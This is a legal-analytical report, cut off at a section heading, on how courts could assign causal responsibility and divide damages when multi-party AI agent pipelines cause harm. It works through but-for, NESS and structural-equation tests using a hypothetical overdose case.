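# Assigning causal responsibility for harms produced by multi-component AI pipelines

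## The parties, the pipeline and what a court must find

Causal responsibility, in law, is the link between what a person or company did and a harm that someone else suffered. Courts in the United States and England look for that link before they award damages for an injury or convict anyone of a crime defined by its result, such as manslaughter. The link is harder to trace when the harm comes from an AI system with parts from several companies, because the error usually passes through most of those parts before it reaches the victim. A court then has to decide whose conduct caused the harm and how much each responsible party pays.

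The systems at issue are mostly AI agents. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, uses the term for AI systems that organisations deploy with little or no human oversight and that interact with their environment on their own. For example, an agent that handles prescriptions places the order itself instead of suggesting a dose to a pharmacist. The word "pipeline" covers the model, the agent software around it, the tools it calls and any step at which a human approves something. Litigation is at an early stage. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* as a test of whether laws written for human conduct can deal, after the event, with breaches by AI agents that a company operates.

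### How an agentic pipeline works

An agent is largely ordinary software wrapped around a language model, which often runs on another company's servers. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the two interact. The agent software sends the model a plain-language description of what the agent is for. When a user's request arrives, the software assesses the situation and passes the request on. The model returns text and instructions to use particular tools, such as "look up this patient" or "check this dose". The software approves or refuses those instructions, runs the tools, reassesses the situation using the results, and either repeats the cycle or answers the user.

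An error can enter at any of these steps and then pass to later steps as ordinary text. The model receives a wrong number from a database in the same form as a correct one.

Utah already has a service of this kind. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions with a multi-agent AI system. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the service covers 192 drugs. An outside identity service confirms who the patient is. The patient photographs the pill bottle, and image-recognition software reads the drug and dose from the label. Doctronic then queries Surescripts, an outside source of prescription data, and hands the case to a human clinician if a newer prescription shows a different dose. Otherwise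 the system asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, applies clinical guidelines and sends the renewal to a pharmacy. Physicians check the early cases.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites company data showing that patients made 2,317 requests from January to September 2026, and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. The article also cites researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, who point out that when a doctor renews a prescription wrongly, there is a named clinician with a licence and an insurer. Responsibility for a wrong renewal by Doctronic is spread over five parties: the developer, a physician on contract who checked some earlier requests, the pharmacy, the state regulator and the patient, who accepted the terms of service with a click.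 The state's agreement leaves an injured patient's legal remedies intact, but a patient who sues must still show whose conduct caused the injury.

Four parties recur in pipelines like this one, and their positions differ a good deal.

| Party | Controls | Knows | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, and the terms on which others use the model | How the model does on general tests; little about any one pharmacy | The model's behaviour, for every customer at once |
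| Deployer | The agent software, the choice of model and tools, the points where humans check | The task and the customers; little about the model's training | Instructions, limits and checks, or whether to use an agent at all |
| Tool provider | The database, connector or program, and its updates | Its own data; often not what the caller will do with an answer | Entries, alerts and the format of replies |
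| User | The request, and any approval | The case in hand, such as the patient's history | The wording of the request, alert settings, how closely to read before approving |

No party in the table sees the whole pipeline, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about AI supply chains generally. Part of the reason is commercial. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, observes that companies licensing out AI may withhold trade secrets, including safety information, and that each firm typically has contracts only with the firms next to it in the chain. The model developer may therefore have made contractual promises to a pharmacy but none to the pharmacy's patient.

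When a company builds an AI system for a single task, the developer and deployer often work together and can foresee the same harms. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) finds a much larger conceptual distance between the developer of a general-purpose model and the eventual injury. That developer may still be able to prevent the injury, however. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that some risks, such as a model reproducing sensitive training data, are best handled in the model itself, because otherwise every downstream firm has to build its own overlapping safeguard. A tendency to misread units of measurement looks like a fault of this sort, since the pharmacy can catch the errors but cannot fix the model.

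In this report, "deployer" means the party that builds the model into a service and puts it to work. The EU AI Act defines the term differently. Under the Act, a "provider" develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a "deployer" uses a system "under its authority". An online pharmacy that builds its own agent and uses it with its patients would be both a provider and a deployer under the Act. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applies the Act's definitions in sorting AI incidents.

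A court starts from the elements of a particular claim rather than from a general picture like this one. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* goes straight from such a picture to a verdict. It gives the agent "ultimate responsibility" for shielding the user from harm and the user "final responsibility" for having used the chain at all, so two parties end up ultimately responsible for the same accident.

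### What the claimant or prosecutor has to prove

Negligence is the most likely claim. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the claimant suffered harm, and that the breach caused the harm. According to Herbosch, software developers typically have a duty to build reliable software and a duty to give users adequate instructions for relying on it. A supplier of database software would presumably have much the same duties. A deployer's duty depends on its relationship to the victim, so an online pharmacy should owe its patients the same duty as any other pharmacy, and using an AI agent does not raise the standard. The test for a physician is whether a reasonably competent physician would have acted similarly.

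In a product liability claim, the claimant must show that the AI system counts as a product, that the defendant sold it, and that a defect in it caused the damage while the product was unaltered. United States law has not settled whether a model on a remote server counts as a product. A pharmacy that pays for answers from such a model seems to be buying a service, and Tschider expects most claims about AI without a physical body to be brought in negligence. Herbosch thinks courts will probably interpret "product" broadly enough to include such models. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, to manufacturers of software and of defective components.

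American product liability is less strict than its reputation suggests. Herbosch argues that courts typically treat the stray errors of an imperfect AI system as a question of design, and judge a design by whether a reasonable alternative existed. Where liability is strict, a claimant has to connect the harm only to the defect, rather than to careless conduct as in negligence. Suppose a patient can show that the model misread a unit, but not that better training would have prevented the error. She has a weak negligence case, but may have a good product liability case if the court accepts the misreading as a defect.

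A criminal charge requires a prohibited act and the state of mind specified by the offence, such as intention, recklessness or gross negligence. If the offence involves causing a result, the prosecutor must also prove that the act caused it. Failing to act is usually not a crime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives exceptions for people whose status imposes a duty, people who undertook to help and people who created the danger. A clinician's duty to a patient would plausibly qualify, but it is more doubtful that any duty of a database company would.

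Civil and criminal courts apply sharply different standards of proof. In a civil case, the claimant must show that causation is more likely than not, which English law calls the balance of probabilities. The claimant bears this burden even when the science is hard, as Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation* shows for claims about toxic substances. Herbosch mentions other legal systems where the civil threshold approaches 90 per cent. In a criminal case, the prosecutor must prove causation beyond reasonable doubt. So if the best expert evidence indicates a 70 per cent chance that a working safeguard would have stopped an overdose, an American or English claimant can win on causation, but a prosecutor should lose.

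### Factual cause, legal cause and the but-for test

Lawyers in the Anglo-American tradition split causation in two. A factual cause is conduct that in fact contributed to the harm. A legal cause, or proximate cause, is a factual cause close enough to the harm, or to the risk that made the conduct wrongful, for liability to attach. The older name misleads, because the "proximate" cause is often not the nearest one, and Open Casebook, a collection of law-school teaching texts, explains that the Restatement (Third) of Torts now says "scope of liability" instead. (The Restatement is the American Law Institute's summary of tort law. Courts often follow it, though it does not bind them.)

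*Regina v. Blaue*, an English criminal case, illustrates the difference between factual and legal causation. A man stabbed a woman who then refused medical treatment on religious grounds, knowing that she would die without it. Factual causation was easy to establish because she would have lived had he not stabbed her. The dispute was over whether he should be held legally responsible for her death. In AI pipelines, the corresponding disputes concern intervening acts, such as a clinician's approval or the agent's own choice. They arise only for a party whose conduct has already been found to be a factual cause of the harm.

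At that stage the standard tool is the but-for test. Under section 26 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook's *Causation in Fact* reproduces, conduct is a factual cause when the harm "would not have occurred absent the conduct". The court asks whether the victim would still have been hurt without the defendant's wrong. In *Bostock v. Clayton Cty*, a 2020 employment discrimination case, the U.S. Supreme Court said the method is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", and added that events often have several but-for causes. Finding one cause therefore does not rule out another. An insurer once refused to admit that its drunk customer had caused a crash by driving through a stop sign, arguing that the real cause might have been the drink, her speed or her inattention. The court of appeals upheld the sanctions against the insurer.

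When a court imagines what would have happened without the fault, it removes only the fault and leaves the rest of the defendant's business in place. A pharmacy does not cause an overdose, in the relevant sense, merely by being open. The court must also imagine careful conduct in place of the fault, which is difficult with AI. Herbosch points out that even a well-trained system sometimes errs, so replacing a careless developer with a careful one does not guarantee a correct output. Suppose, with invented figures, that careful training gives 2 misreadings in every 10,000 orders and careless training gives 3. Then only one in three of the careless system's misreadings is due to the carelessness, and a claimant with no better evidence cannot show that carelessness was more likely than not the cause.

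The same problem arises in older cases. In *New York Central RR. v. Grimstad*, a crewman fell from a tug that had no life preserver and drowned. Whether one would have saved him depends on whether anyone would have thought to throw it, and thrown it far enough and in time (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

### The dosing case

Consider a hypothetical case, simpler than Utah's, in which everyone knows exactly what happened, so the test can be applied without these problems of proof. A clinician (the user) sends a refill request to an online pharmacy (the deployer). The pharmacy's agent runs on a developer's model and consults a dose-limit database supplied by a tool provider. The patient receives ten times the right dose and suffers bodily injury, with damages of $1,000,000. The case has four variants.

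1. The model misreads a unit, and the database fails to block the order. Either one working properly would have prevented the harm.
2. The model misreads a unit, and the database holds a corrupted entry. Each error alone would have produced the overdose.
3. Two sub-agents, which are smaller agents handling parts of the job, write identical faulty orders. The pharmacy dispenses on one. A minute later its system rejects the other as a duplicate.
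4. The model errs, the database never sends its warning, and the clinician had muted warnings. The warning would have worked only if the database had sent it and the clinician had read it.

We assume that each fault is a breach of duty by the party responsible for that component or setting, and that the component would have worked if that party had been careful. We also assume that the pharmacy took reasonable care, because if it was careless in letting the agent order without a pharmacist's check, and a check would have caught the dose, the missing check is a but-for cause in all four variants.

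**Variant 1** is easy to resolve. Correcting the model alone would have sent the order out at the right dose, and correcting the database alone would have blocked the order. The developer and the tool provider are therefore both factual causes of the whole injury, and neither can avoid that finding by blaming the other. Cases in which several faults were each necessary are common in tort law, and the test handles them well.

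The but-for test fails in **variant 2**. If only the model were corrected, the corrupted entry would still produce the overdose, and if only the entry were corrected, the model's misreading would still produce it. Neither error was necessary, so neither the developer nor the tool provider is a but-for cause, and the patient has nobody to sue. Correcting both errors would have saved her, but the test allows only one change at a time. This is overdetermination, in which two or more causes operate together and each would have been enough alone. The textbook example is two fires that merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. The result is harsh and also perverse, because the patient could have recovered in full if only the developer had been careless, but loses her claim because a second company was careless too.

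**Variant 3** looks similar on paper. Suppose a different company supplied each sub-agent. Without the order that the pharmacy dispensed, the other order would have had nothing to duplicate, and the patient would have received the same overdose a minute later. Without the rejected order, nothing changes. The test again clears both companies. But most people would not treat them alike, since one order reached the patient and the other never left the system. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the harm before another, which would also have produced it, can take effect. In the fire example, the first fire burns the house down and the second arrives at the ashes. The test is right about the company behind the rejected order and wrong about the company behind the dispensed one. (If a single company had supplied both sub-agents and the same carelessness lay behind both orders, the difficulty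 would vanish, because taking away that carelessness would remove both orders.)

In variant 1, the overdose happens only if the model errs and the database fails. In variants 2 and 3, either fault is enough. The but-for test depends only on whether the harm would still have occurred without a given fault, not on how it occurred, so it cannot distinguish variant 2, where both faults did the damage, from variant 3, where only one did. Dissatisfaction with this result led to rival tests of factual cause. One of the best known is the NESS test, which is built on sufficient sets of conditions.

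**Variant 4** combines the two forms. The overdose happens if the model errs *and* either the database sends no warning *or* the clinician has muted warnings. If the model had not erred, the patient would have been safe, so the developer is a but-for cause. If the database had sent a warning, the clinician would not have seen it, and if the clinician had left warnings on, none would have arrived. The tool provider and the clinician therefore each escape liability because of the other's failure, and the developer faces the whole claim.

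Courts follow the test more closely here than they do with the fires. They regularly hold each of two culpable fire-setters liable, but where two people each failed to prevent a harm and either failure was enough, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that courts usually, but not always, hold neither liable. That may seem tolerable when the developer has to pay, but a negligence claim against the developer fails if no reasonable amount of training would have prevented this misreading. The tool provider and the clinician both neglected a safeguard, but each can then truthfully reply that doing the job properly would have changed nothing.

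## The view that existing tests of factual cause are enough

On one view, courts need no new doctrine for AI pipelines, because they dealt with overdetermined harm long before AI agents existed and seldom let every wrongdoer escape liability. A judge can keep the but-for test for ordinary cases such as variant 1 and use a broader test of factual cause, the NESS test, where the but-for test fails. Richard Wright, the American tort scholar who named the NESS test, has argued for forty years that it captures what courts and ordinary people already mean when they say something contributed to a harm.

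### The merging fires

In October 1918, after a long drought, winds of up to 76 miles an hour drove several fires across northern Minnesota, and Jacob Anderson lost his property. He blamed a bog fire that a railway locomotive had started. The railway pointed to other fires, of unknown origin, that had come from the west and northwest.

The railway had a promising defence under the but-for test, since the other fires might have burned the property anyway. It relied on *Cook*, an 1898 Wisconsin decision, for the rule that a railway is not liable if fires for which nobody was responsible would have done the damage by themselves. The trial judge told the jurors to hold the railway liable if its fire was "a material or substantial element" in the loss. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Anderson* (146 Minn. 430, 1920). It said it would not follow *Cook* if *Cook* excused a railway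 whose fire had merged with one for which nobody was responsible.

In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), the Wisconsin Supreme Court also held a railway liable after its fire had merged with another. *Kingston* is the clearer precedent because only there does the evidence seem to have established that each fire could have destroyed the property alone, as Wright (2001) points out in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*. Anderson had to prove only that the railway's fire contributed, not that it was necessary or sufficient.

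Under these precedents, the patient in variant 2 should win against both the developer and the tool provider. Her position is less certain if nobody was at fault for the corrupted entry, for example because a disk failed without warning. A court that followed *Anderson* would still hold the developer liable. Wright would call the misreading a factual cause but would excuse the developer at a later stage, because the patient would almost certainly have suffered the same overdose from the corrupted entry, for which nobody was liable.

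### "Substantial factor" and its replacement

For most of the twentieth century, the American term for a cause like the railway's fire was "substantial factor". The first Restatement (1934) and the second (1965) both required a negligent act to be a substantial factor in bringing about the harm. The but-for test still governed most cases, except when two "actively operating" forces were each sufficient to bring about the harm.

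The phrase "substantial factor" let a jury reach the right answer about merged fires but gave it no method for getting there. Wright and Puppe (2016) note in *Causation* that a word like "factor" merely restates the causal question. "Substantial" makes matters worse, because it encourages jurors to ask how important a contribution was when they should first ask whether there was one. The second Restatement listed considerations for them to weigh, including how much time had passed and whether the defendant had set in motion a force that was still active when the harm occurred. Both would count against finding that a corrupted database entry left unnoticed for six months was a substantial factor, although it might have produced the overdose just as surely as the model's misreading did.

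Courts also used the phrase "substantial factor" in cases where the harm was not overdetermined. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales*, a 1991 California case, a child drowned, and the defendants' negligence was clearly a but-for cause. The court still approved a "substantial factor" instruction, mainly because the alternative contained the words "proximate cause". In one study, almost a quarter of the people interviewed misunderstood those words, some as "approximate cause".

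The American Law Institute dropped "substantial factor" from the causation provisions of the Restatement (Third), published in 2010, because the term mixed factual cause with the separate question of how far liability should extend. Section 26 contains the but-for test, and section 27 covers multiple sufficient causes. Under section 27, if several acts occur and each would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time without the others, each counts as a factual cause. This resolves variant 2 in the patient's favour.

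Variant 3 is harder to fit into section 27. Without the dispensed order, the overdose would have come a minute later. If that counts as "at the same time", the company behind the rejected order is a factual cause, which is wrong. Wright and Puppe note that the official comments send preemption cases back to section 26 to avoid this result, but under the but-for test there, neither company is a factual cause. They add that section 27 refers only to "acts", so it is hard to apply to the missing and muted warnings in variant 4. The comments rely on the NESS test, so a court has to understand NESS to apply section 27 sensibly.

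### The NESS test

NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The idea comes from Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959), which treated a condition as causally relevant if it was needed to complete a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. In 1985 Wright removed several restrictions that Hart and Honoré had added and gave the test its name. Ingeborg Puppe, a German criminal lawyer, had independently reached much the same test in 1980.

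A condition is a cause of a harm under NESS if someone can name a set of conditions that passes three checks:

- Every condition in the set actually occurred.
- The set was sufficient for the harm.
- Without the condition in question, the set would not have been sufficient.

The third check keeps out irrelevant facts. Wright's example is a pink ribbon in the hair of the woman who started a fire. A set containing the fire, dry fuel and oxygen is sufficient without the ribbon, so the ribbon is not a cause. When two fires merge, each fire forms a separate sufficient set with the same background conditions. Both sets occurred in full, so both fires are causes. Where there is only one sufficient set, as in variant 1, every necessary element of the set is also a but-for cause, and the two tests agree.

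Conditions are "sufficient" for a harm, in the sense used here, only if every step by which a cause of that kind produces a harm of that kind took place. It is not enough that the conditions made the harm inevitable. For example, a fire that reaches a house after it has already burned down does not meet this test, because a fire can burn down a house only if it arrives while the house is still standing.

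The table applies these checks to the three variants where the but-for test failed. It leaves out background conditions that all the sets share, such as the patient taking the drug. For variant 2, suppose the agent calculates one dose from the clinician's request and another from the database, and orders the larger.

| Variant | Candidate set | Did all of it occur? | Faults needed for the set |
|---|---|---|---|
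| 2 | Model misreads the unit; agent orders the larger dose; pharmacy dispenses it | Yes | Misreading |
| 2 | Database entry is corrupt; agent orders the larger dose; pharmacy dispenses it | Yes | Corrupted entry |
| 3 | One sub-agent sends a faulty order; pharmacy accepts that order and dispenses on it | Yes | The order on which the pharmacy dispensed |
| 3 | The other sub-agent sends a faulty order; pharmacy accepts that order and dispenses on it | No, because the pharmacy rejected it | None |
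| 4 | Model errs; database sends no warning; pharmacy dispenses | Yes | Model's error and missing warning |
| 4 | Model errs; clinician has muted warnings; pharmacy dispenses | Yes | Model's error and muting |

In **variant 2** the developer and the tool provider are both causes of the whole overdose. That result depends on how the agent software combines its inputs. Suppose the agent instead consulted the database only when the model returned no figure. Since the model did return one, the agent would never have read the corrupted entry, and the misreading alone would have caused the overdose. The two companies made the same mistakes in both versions, so a court has to know which values the agent used, not just that both were wrong.

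In variant 3, the company behind the dispensed order is a cause and the company behind the rejected order is not, as most people would say.

Defenders of the but-for test have tried to get the same answer by describing the harm more precisely. If the harm is "an overdose at 12:01 on order A", then order A was necessary for it. Wright and Puppe object that this assumes the conclusion, because nobody would choose that description without already knowing which order caused the overdose. The same method would make the patient's hat a cause of "an overdose to a patient in a hat". Another proposal is to suppose that neither fault occurred and call each a cause if the harm disappears. This gives the right answer in variant 2 but wrongly counts the rejected order as a cause in variant 3.

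Jurors are not expected to work through the full analysis of sets, which Wright predicts even his own readers will find tedious. For practical use, he proposes asking whether the conduct was necessary for the injury, sufficient independently of its competitors, or at least part of a causal sequence that actually ran through to the injury. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept NESS and that courts increasingly do so once they are told about it. In one American example, a federal appeals court adopted the test in 2009 and then found that the claimants had not met it, which suggests that adopting NESS does not guarantee that claimants win. But few judges had heard of the test by 2016, on Wright and Puppe's own account, so the view that courts already have the tools describes the tests available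 in law better than it describes what courts usually do.

### Unused brakes and muted warnings

According to the table, all three parties in **variant 4** are causes of the overdose. This would avoid the unattractive result that the tool provider and the clinician each escape causal responsibility by blaming the other. But Wright rejects this conclusion because he thinks that when two safeguards fail along the same chain, one failure usually preempts the other. He has changed his mind about which failure preempts which.

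The standard example is *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams*, a 1928 Alabama case. As scholars usually tell it, a company rented out a car with defective brakes, the driver never tried to brake, and the car hit a pedestrian. Neither working brakes nor an attempt to brake would have prevented the collision on its own.

In 2001 Wright argued that only the driver's failure to brake was a cause. The condition of the brakes matters only once somebody presses the pedal, and the driver never did, so the defect had no effect. He found the same pattern in other cases. A hotel had no fire escape, but the guest who died had not looked for one. A fireplace manufacturer supplied poor instructions, but the carpenter did not read them. In each case the court found that the party who failed to supply the safeguard had not caused the injury.

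David Fischer, another tort scholar, had objected in 1992 that Wright's reasoning works equally well in reverse. One can build a sufficient set around the defective brakes and leave out the driver, or do the opposite. Fischer described both omissions as sufficient causes and thought courts chose between them on policy grounds. Hart and Honoré's example of two switches lends this some support. Two people each have a duty to turn off a switch, the fire can be prevented only if both do so, and neither does. Almost everyone calls both omissions causes. Wright agrees, but only because neither switch depends on the other, whereas brakes work only if the driver presses the pedal.

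Wright (2025), in *Rethinking the Saunders braking case*, reverses his earlier answer. He argues that an omission of this kind causes harm by making a protective process fail, and that "You cannot cause the failure of an already failed causal process," so the cause is the first omission that ensures that the process will fail. If the brakes were defective, braking had already failed before the driver neglected to brake, so the rental company caused the injury and the driver's inaction did not. Wright also concedes that he and others had misdescribed *Saunders*, because the Alabama court found too little evidence that the brakes were defective. The case is therefore poor authority for either position.

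The choice between these rules matters for variant 4. Suppose the clinician mutes warnings on Monday, a faulty update stops the database from sending them on Tuesday, and the overdose follows on Friday. Under Wright's 2001 rule the missing warning is the cause, because a database has to send a warning before a clinician can miss it. The 2025 rule seems to depend on how quickly each party could have put things right:

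- If the clinician could unmute with one click but the database needed a two-day repair, the warning was beyond rescue by Wednesday and the tool provider is the cause.
- If the clinician needed a week to get the setting changed, the warning was beyond rescue on Monday and the clinician is the cause.
- If both could have fixed the problem at once, neither failure was final until Friday and both are causes.

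Repair times seem a poor basis for deciding who contributed to an overdose. Fischer's position that both omissions are causes seems better for pipelines. It gives the same answer whichever setting changed first, and it lets a court compare the two parties' faults when dividing damages. Its drawback is that a supplier could be a cause of harm through a defect in a safeguard that nobody would have used, contrary to the decisions about the hotel and the fireplace. But those decisions give limited guidance on variant 4. The person who failed to look for the fire escape was the victim himself, and in *Saunders* the claimant apparently sued only the rental company. Neither court had to decide a case in which two careless defendants would both escape liability.

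Many failures of automated systems do not raise this difficulty. In 2025, in a case resembling variant 1, a Florida jury held both Tesla and a driver liable for a crash in which the driver had bent down to pick up a phone. Tesla's design let the driver override automatic braking by pressing the accelerator. Wright thinks the jury was right and that an ordinary but-for analysis is enough, because an attentive driver would have stopped in time, and so would a car whose automatic braking could not be overridden.

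### Many small contributions

So far each fault has been large enough to matter by itself, at least if the competing fault is absent. Pollution cases can involve faults that are each too small to matter alone. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, decided in New York in 1904, twenty-six mill owners discharged waste into a creek, and the stench made a downstream property useless. Each owner's discharge was "merely nominal", and removing any one discharge would apparently have changed nothing. The court held that the defendants together had caused the injury, although no single defendant had.

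The NESS test resolves this apparent paradox. Suppose, with an invented threshold, that any fifteen of the discharges, but no fewer, were enough to ruin the property. For any mill, we can choose fourteen others so that all fifteen discharges occurred, were sufficient together, and would not have been sufficient without that mill. The test requires only one such set for each mill, and there are about 4.5 million ways to choose the other fourteen.

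The structure of some pipelines produces this pattern. A cautious pharmacy might ask three models from three developers for a dose and follow the majority. If all three give the same wrong answer, no developer is a but-for cause, because the other two models would have outvoted a correct one. No single answer was sufficient to produce the wrong dose either. Under NESS, each developer is a cause, because its model's answer and one other were enough for a majority. Puppe and Wright both use voting examples of this kind, and they note that the German Federal Court of Justice faced such a case in 1990.

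Wright and Puppe disagree about contributions of different sizes. Suppose the damage requires fifteen units of waste, and one factory discharges fifteen and another eleven. Wright counts both as causes, because the smaller discharge completes a sufficient set that includes "at least four" units from the larger. Puppe counts only the larger factory, because only its waste was enough by itself. Both scholars can claim to apply NESS. The test also gives only a yes or a no, so a party that supplied 1 per cent of the waste is a cause in the same sense as one that supplied 40 per cent. Anyone who wants numerical degrees of responsibility needs another method.

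The UK Supreme Court considered a case with far more contributing causes in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021). Some businesses had insurance against losses from an outbreak of disease within a set distance, often 25 miles, of their premises. After the government closed businesses nationwide because of COVID-19, insurers argued that the local cases had made no difference, since the closures would have happened anyway. The court rejected this use of the but-for test. It gave the example of twenty people who push a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough, and considered each person's involvement a cause. By the same reasoning, every case of the disease that had occurred by the date of a government measure was an equally effective cause of that measure.

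*Arch* shows that senior English judges will accept an event as a cause of a loss even if it was one of many thousands and was neither necessary nor sufficient. But the court was interpreting insurance contracts to decide which losses the parties had agreed to cover, and nobody had to be at fault for catching the disease. A tort court could find the reasoning persuasive without being bound to extend it to careless defendants. In the United States, the Supreme Court came close to this idea in *Paroline* (2014), which concerned compensation for a woman harmed by the circulation of images of her abuse as a child. Wright and Puppe read the decision as using NESS reasoning to treat each person who possessed the images as a cause, even though the justices called such tests a kind of legal fiction.

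Suppose that 300 AI agents query the same dose-limit database within a few seconds. Any 200 queries are enough to crash it, and a hospital patient suffers an overdose as a result. If one company runs all 300 agents and deployed them carelessly, its carelessness satisfies the but-for test, because the database would have kept running if the company had taken proper care.

If the agents belong to 300 different users, no user is a but-for cause. Under NESS, each user whose agent's query helped bring down the database is a cause. Queries that arrived after the crash, like the fire that reached the ashes, did not contribute to the harm, so the server's records could rule out some users as causes.

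NESS treats 300 users as causes of the patient's harm, but quite possibly none of them is liable. Her main difficulty would be showing that each user was careless, since sending one query to a database designed to receive queries is not obviously careless. Under section 36 of the Restatement (Third), a court can also refuse to impose liability for a trivial contribution even when it was a factual cause.

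The developer's position is different if all 300 agents run on the same model. Suppose a flaw in the model makes agents repeat their queries until they get an answer, and that the database would have handled the load without the flaw. The flaw is then a but-for cause of the crash, even if the crash is overdetermined among the users.

### Circularity, preemption and chance

Philosophers have raised three objections to NESS. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, begin with the word "sufficient". Suppose it means that the conditions, together with the laws of nature, guarantee the result. A collapsed bridge stops a ship from reaching port, and a second bridge has collapsed further up the river, where the ship never gets. The second collapse guarantees that the ship will not arrive, so it passes the NESS test, although it did nothing to delay the ship. The rejected order in variant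 3 would pass for the same reason. Given how the pharmacy worked, once that order was in the queue, an overdose was certain with or without the other order.

Wright answers that a sufficient set must complete a *causal* law, in which each step occurs and leads to the next. The second bridge, for example, delays a ship only if the ship reaches it. This requirement handles the bridges and variant 3, but Fumerton and Kress reply that Wright now comes close to "defining causation as causation".

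They seem to be right as a point of philosophy. NESS does not explain what makes one thing produce another. It gives a court a way to combine causal generalisations that the court already accepts. The but-for test has the same limitation, since nobody can say what would have happened without a fault unless they already know how such things work.

The limitation matters less in software than elsewhere. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, restates the test using structural equations, which specify how each variable in a system depends on others. For variant 4, the equation would be overdose = model error AND (no warning sent OR warnings muted). Beckers argues that such equations serve as Wright's causal laws. In a pipeline, engineers can read many of them from the code. For example, a few lines of code reject duplicate orders, and a court can see that they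 blocked the second order without needing a theory of causation. But nobody can yet write an equally clear rule for how a model's training led it to misread a unit.

The preemption objection has a good answer where a fault had to pass through definite steps and did not complete them. The objection still holds for omissions, as Wright's change of mind about the brakes shows. Checking that every step occurred is useful for tracing an order through a system, but much less useful for deciding which of two omissions came first.

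The remaining objection concerns chance. Fumerton and Kress imagine a bomb that goes off when a radioactive atom decays, which might take a thousand years but happens after five minutes. Planting the bomb did not make an explosion certain, or even likely, so it was not part of any set of conditions sufficient for the explosion, yet whoever planted it plainly caused the damage. The but-for test gives the right answer here, but it also fails if a neighbour has planted an ordinary bomb that would have gone off ten minutes later.

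Language models raise the same problem in practice, because a model usually chooses each piece of its answer by a weighted random draw. The same request can produce the right dose 9,997 times and a tenfold error three times. Wright replies that a world with some randomness still has causal laws, though less complete ones. That gives little help to a court that must decide what caused a particular misreading. Puppe would change the test for partly random processes, counting a condition as a cause if it raised the objective probability of the result. Wright objects that every increase in risk would then count as a cause of whatever harm followed.

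Software allows a better answer than either, at least in part, because the "random" draws normally come from a program that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number. If the company running the model recorded that number and the exact conditions of the run, the draw becomes one more condition in the set, and the request, the model and the draw together were sufficient for the misreading. Companies do not always keep such records, and small differences between runs on shared servers can change an output. But even without the records, chance in the model does not prevent a finding that the misreading, once it had occurred, caused the overdose.

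The records cannot show whether the developer's *carelessness* caused the misreading. In the invented figures used earlier, careless training raised the rate of misreadings by half. Puppe would hold the developer responsible for this misreading because of that increase, if the sampling counts as genuinely random. Wright would require evidence about this misreading in particular. Replaying the request with the same draws would help only if the court could compare the result with that of a carefully trained model, which the developer never built.

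## The view that causal shares can be calculated

If a court accepts that the developer, the tool provider and the clinician in variant 4 all caused the overdose, it still has to divide the $1,000,000 among them, which the NESS test cannot do. Some computer scientists think each party's share can be calculated from a formal model. The idea suits AI pipelines better than most accidents, because much of the model can be taken directly from the code. Each side's expert can also check a calculation by rerunning it, which nobody can do with a juror's impression of who contributed most.

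### Structural equations and actual cause

A structural model starts with a list of variables, each standing for something that could have gone differently. Every variable that depends on others gets an equation, and the equation gives the effect of changing one variable by hand, much as an engineer might switch off a component to see what breaks. Variant 4 needs a variable for each of the three faults, one for the overdose, and the equation that already appeared in connection with Beckers:

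overdose = model error AND (no warning sent OR warnings muted)

Everything else, such as the patient taking the drug, is background. Only something with its own variable can come out as a cause.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such models to define an "actual cause", meaning a cause of one particular event. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, sets out the definition, which comes to this in plain words:

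1. The factor and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is a contingency, meaning some setting of the other variables, under which changing the factor would change the outcome. With the factor left as it was, the outcome must still occur under that contingency, even if we reset any of the steps between factor and outcome to what really happened.
3. The factor contains nothing superfluous. ("The model erred and somebody sneezed" is not a cause if "the model erred" is enough.)

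The but-for test is the special case in which the contingency changes nothing. In variant 4, the model's error passes this test, but the missing warning does not, because the clinician had muted warnings. If the clinician had left warnings on, sending the warning would have prevented the overdose, so the missing warning is a cause. The muting is also a cause, because if the warning had been sent, leaving warnings on would have prevented the overdose.

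The resetting rule in condition 2 deals with preemption. In variant 3, the pharmacy dispensed on one sub-agent's order and rejected an identical one. The model has a variable for each order and another for whether the pharmacy dispensed on it. To test the rejected order, we suppose that the other order never existed. Without the resetting rule, the overdose would then depend entirely on the rejected order. The rule resets the dispensing step for that order to its actual value, which is that the pharmacy did not dispense. No overdose then occurs, so the rejected order correctly fails the test.

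Like Fumerton and Kress, Halpern objects that NESS never defines "sufficient", and he offers the equations as a remedy. He also denies that defining causes using a causal model is circular, because the equations describe what interventions would do in general, and the definition is then used to identify which events caused the outcome in a particular case.

### Degree of responsibility

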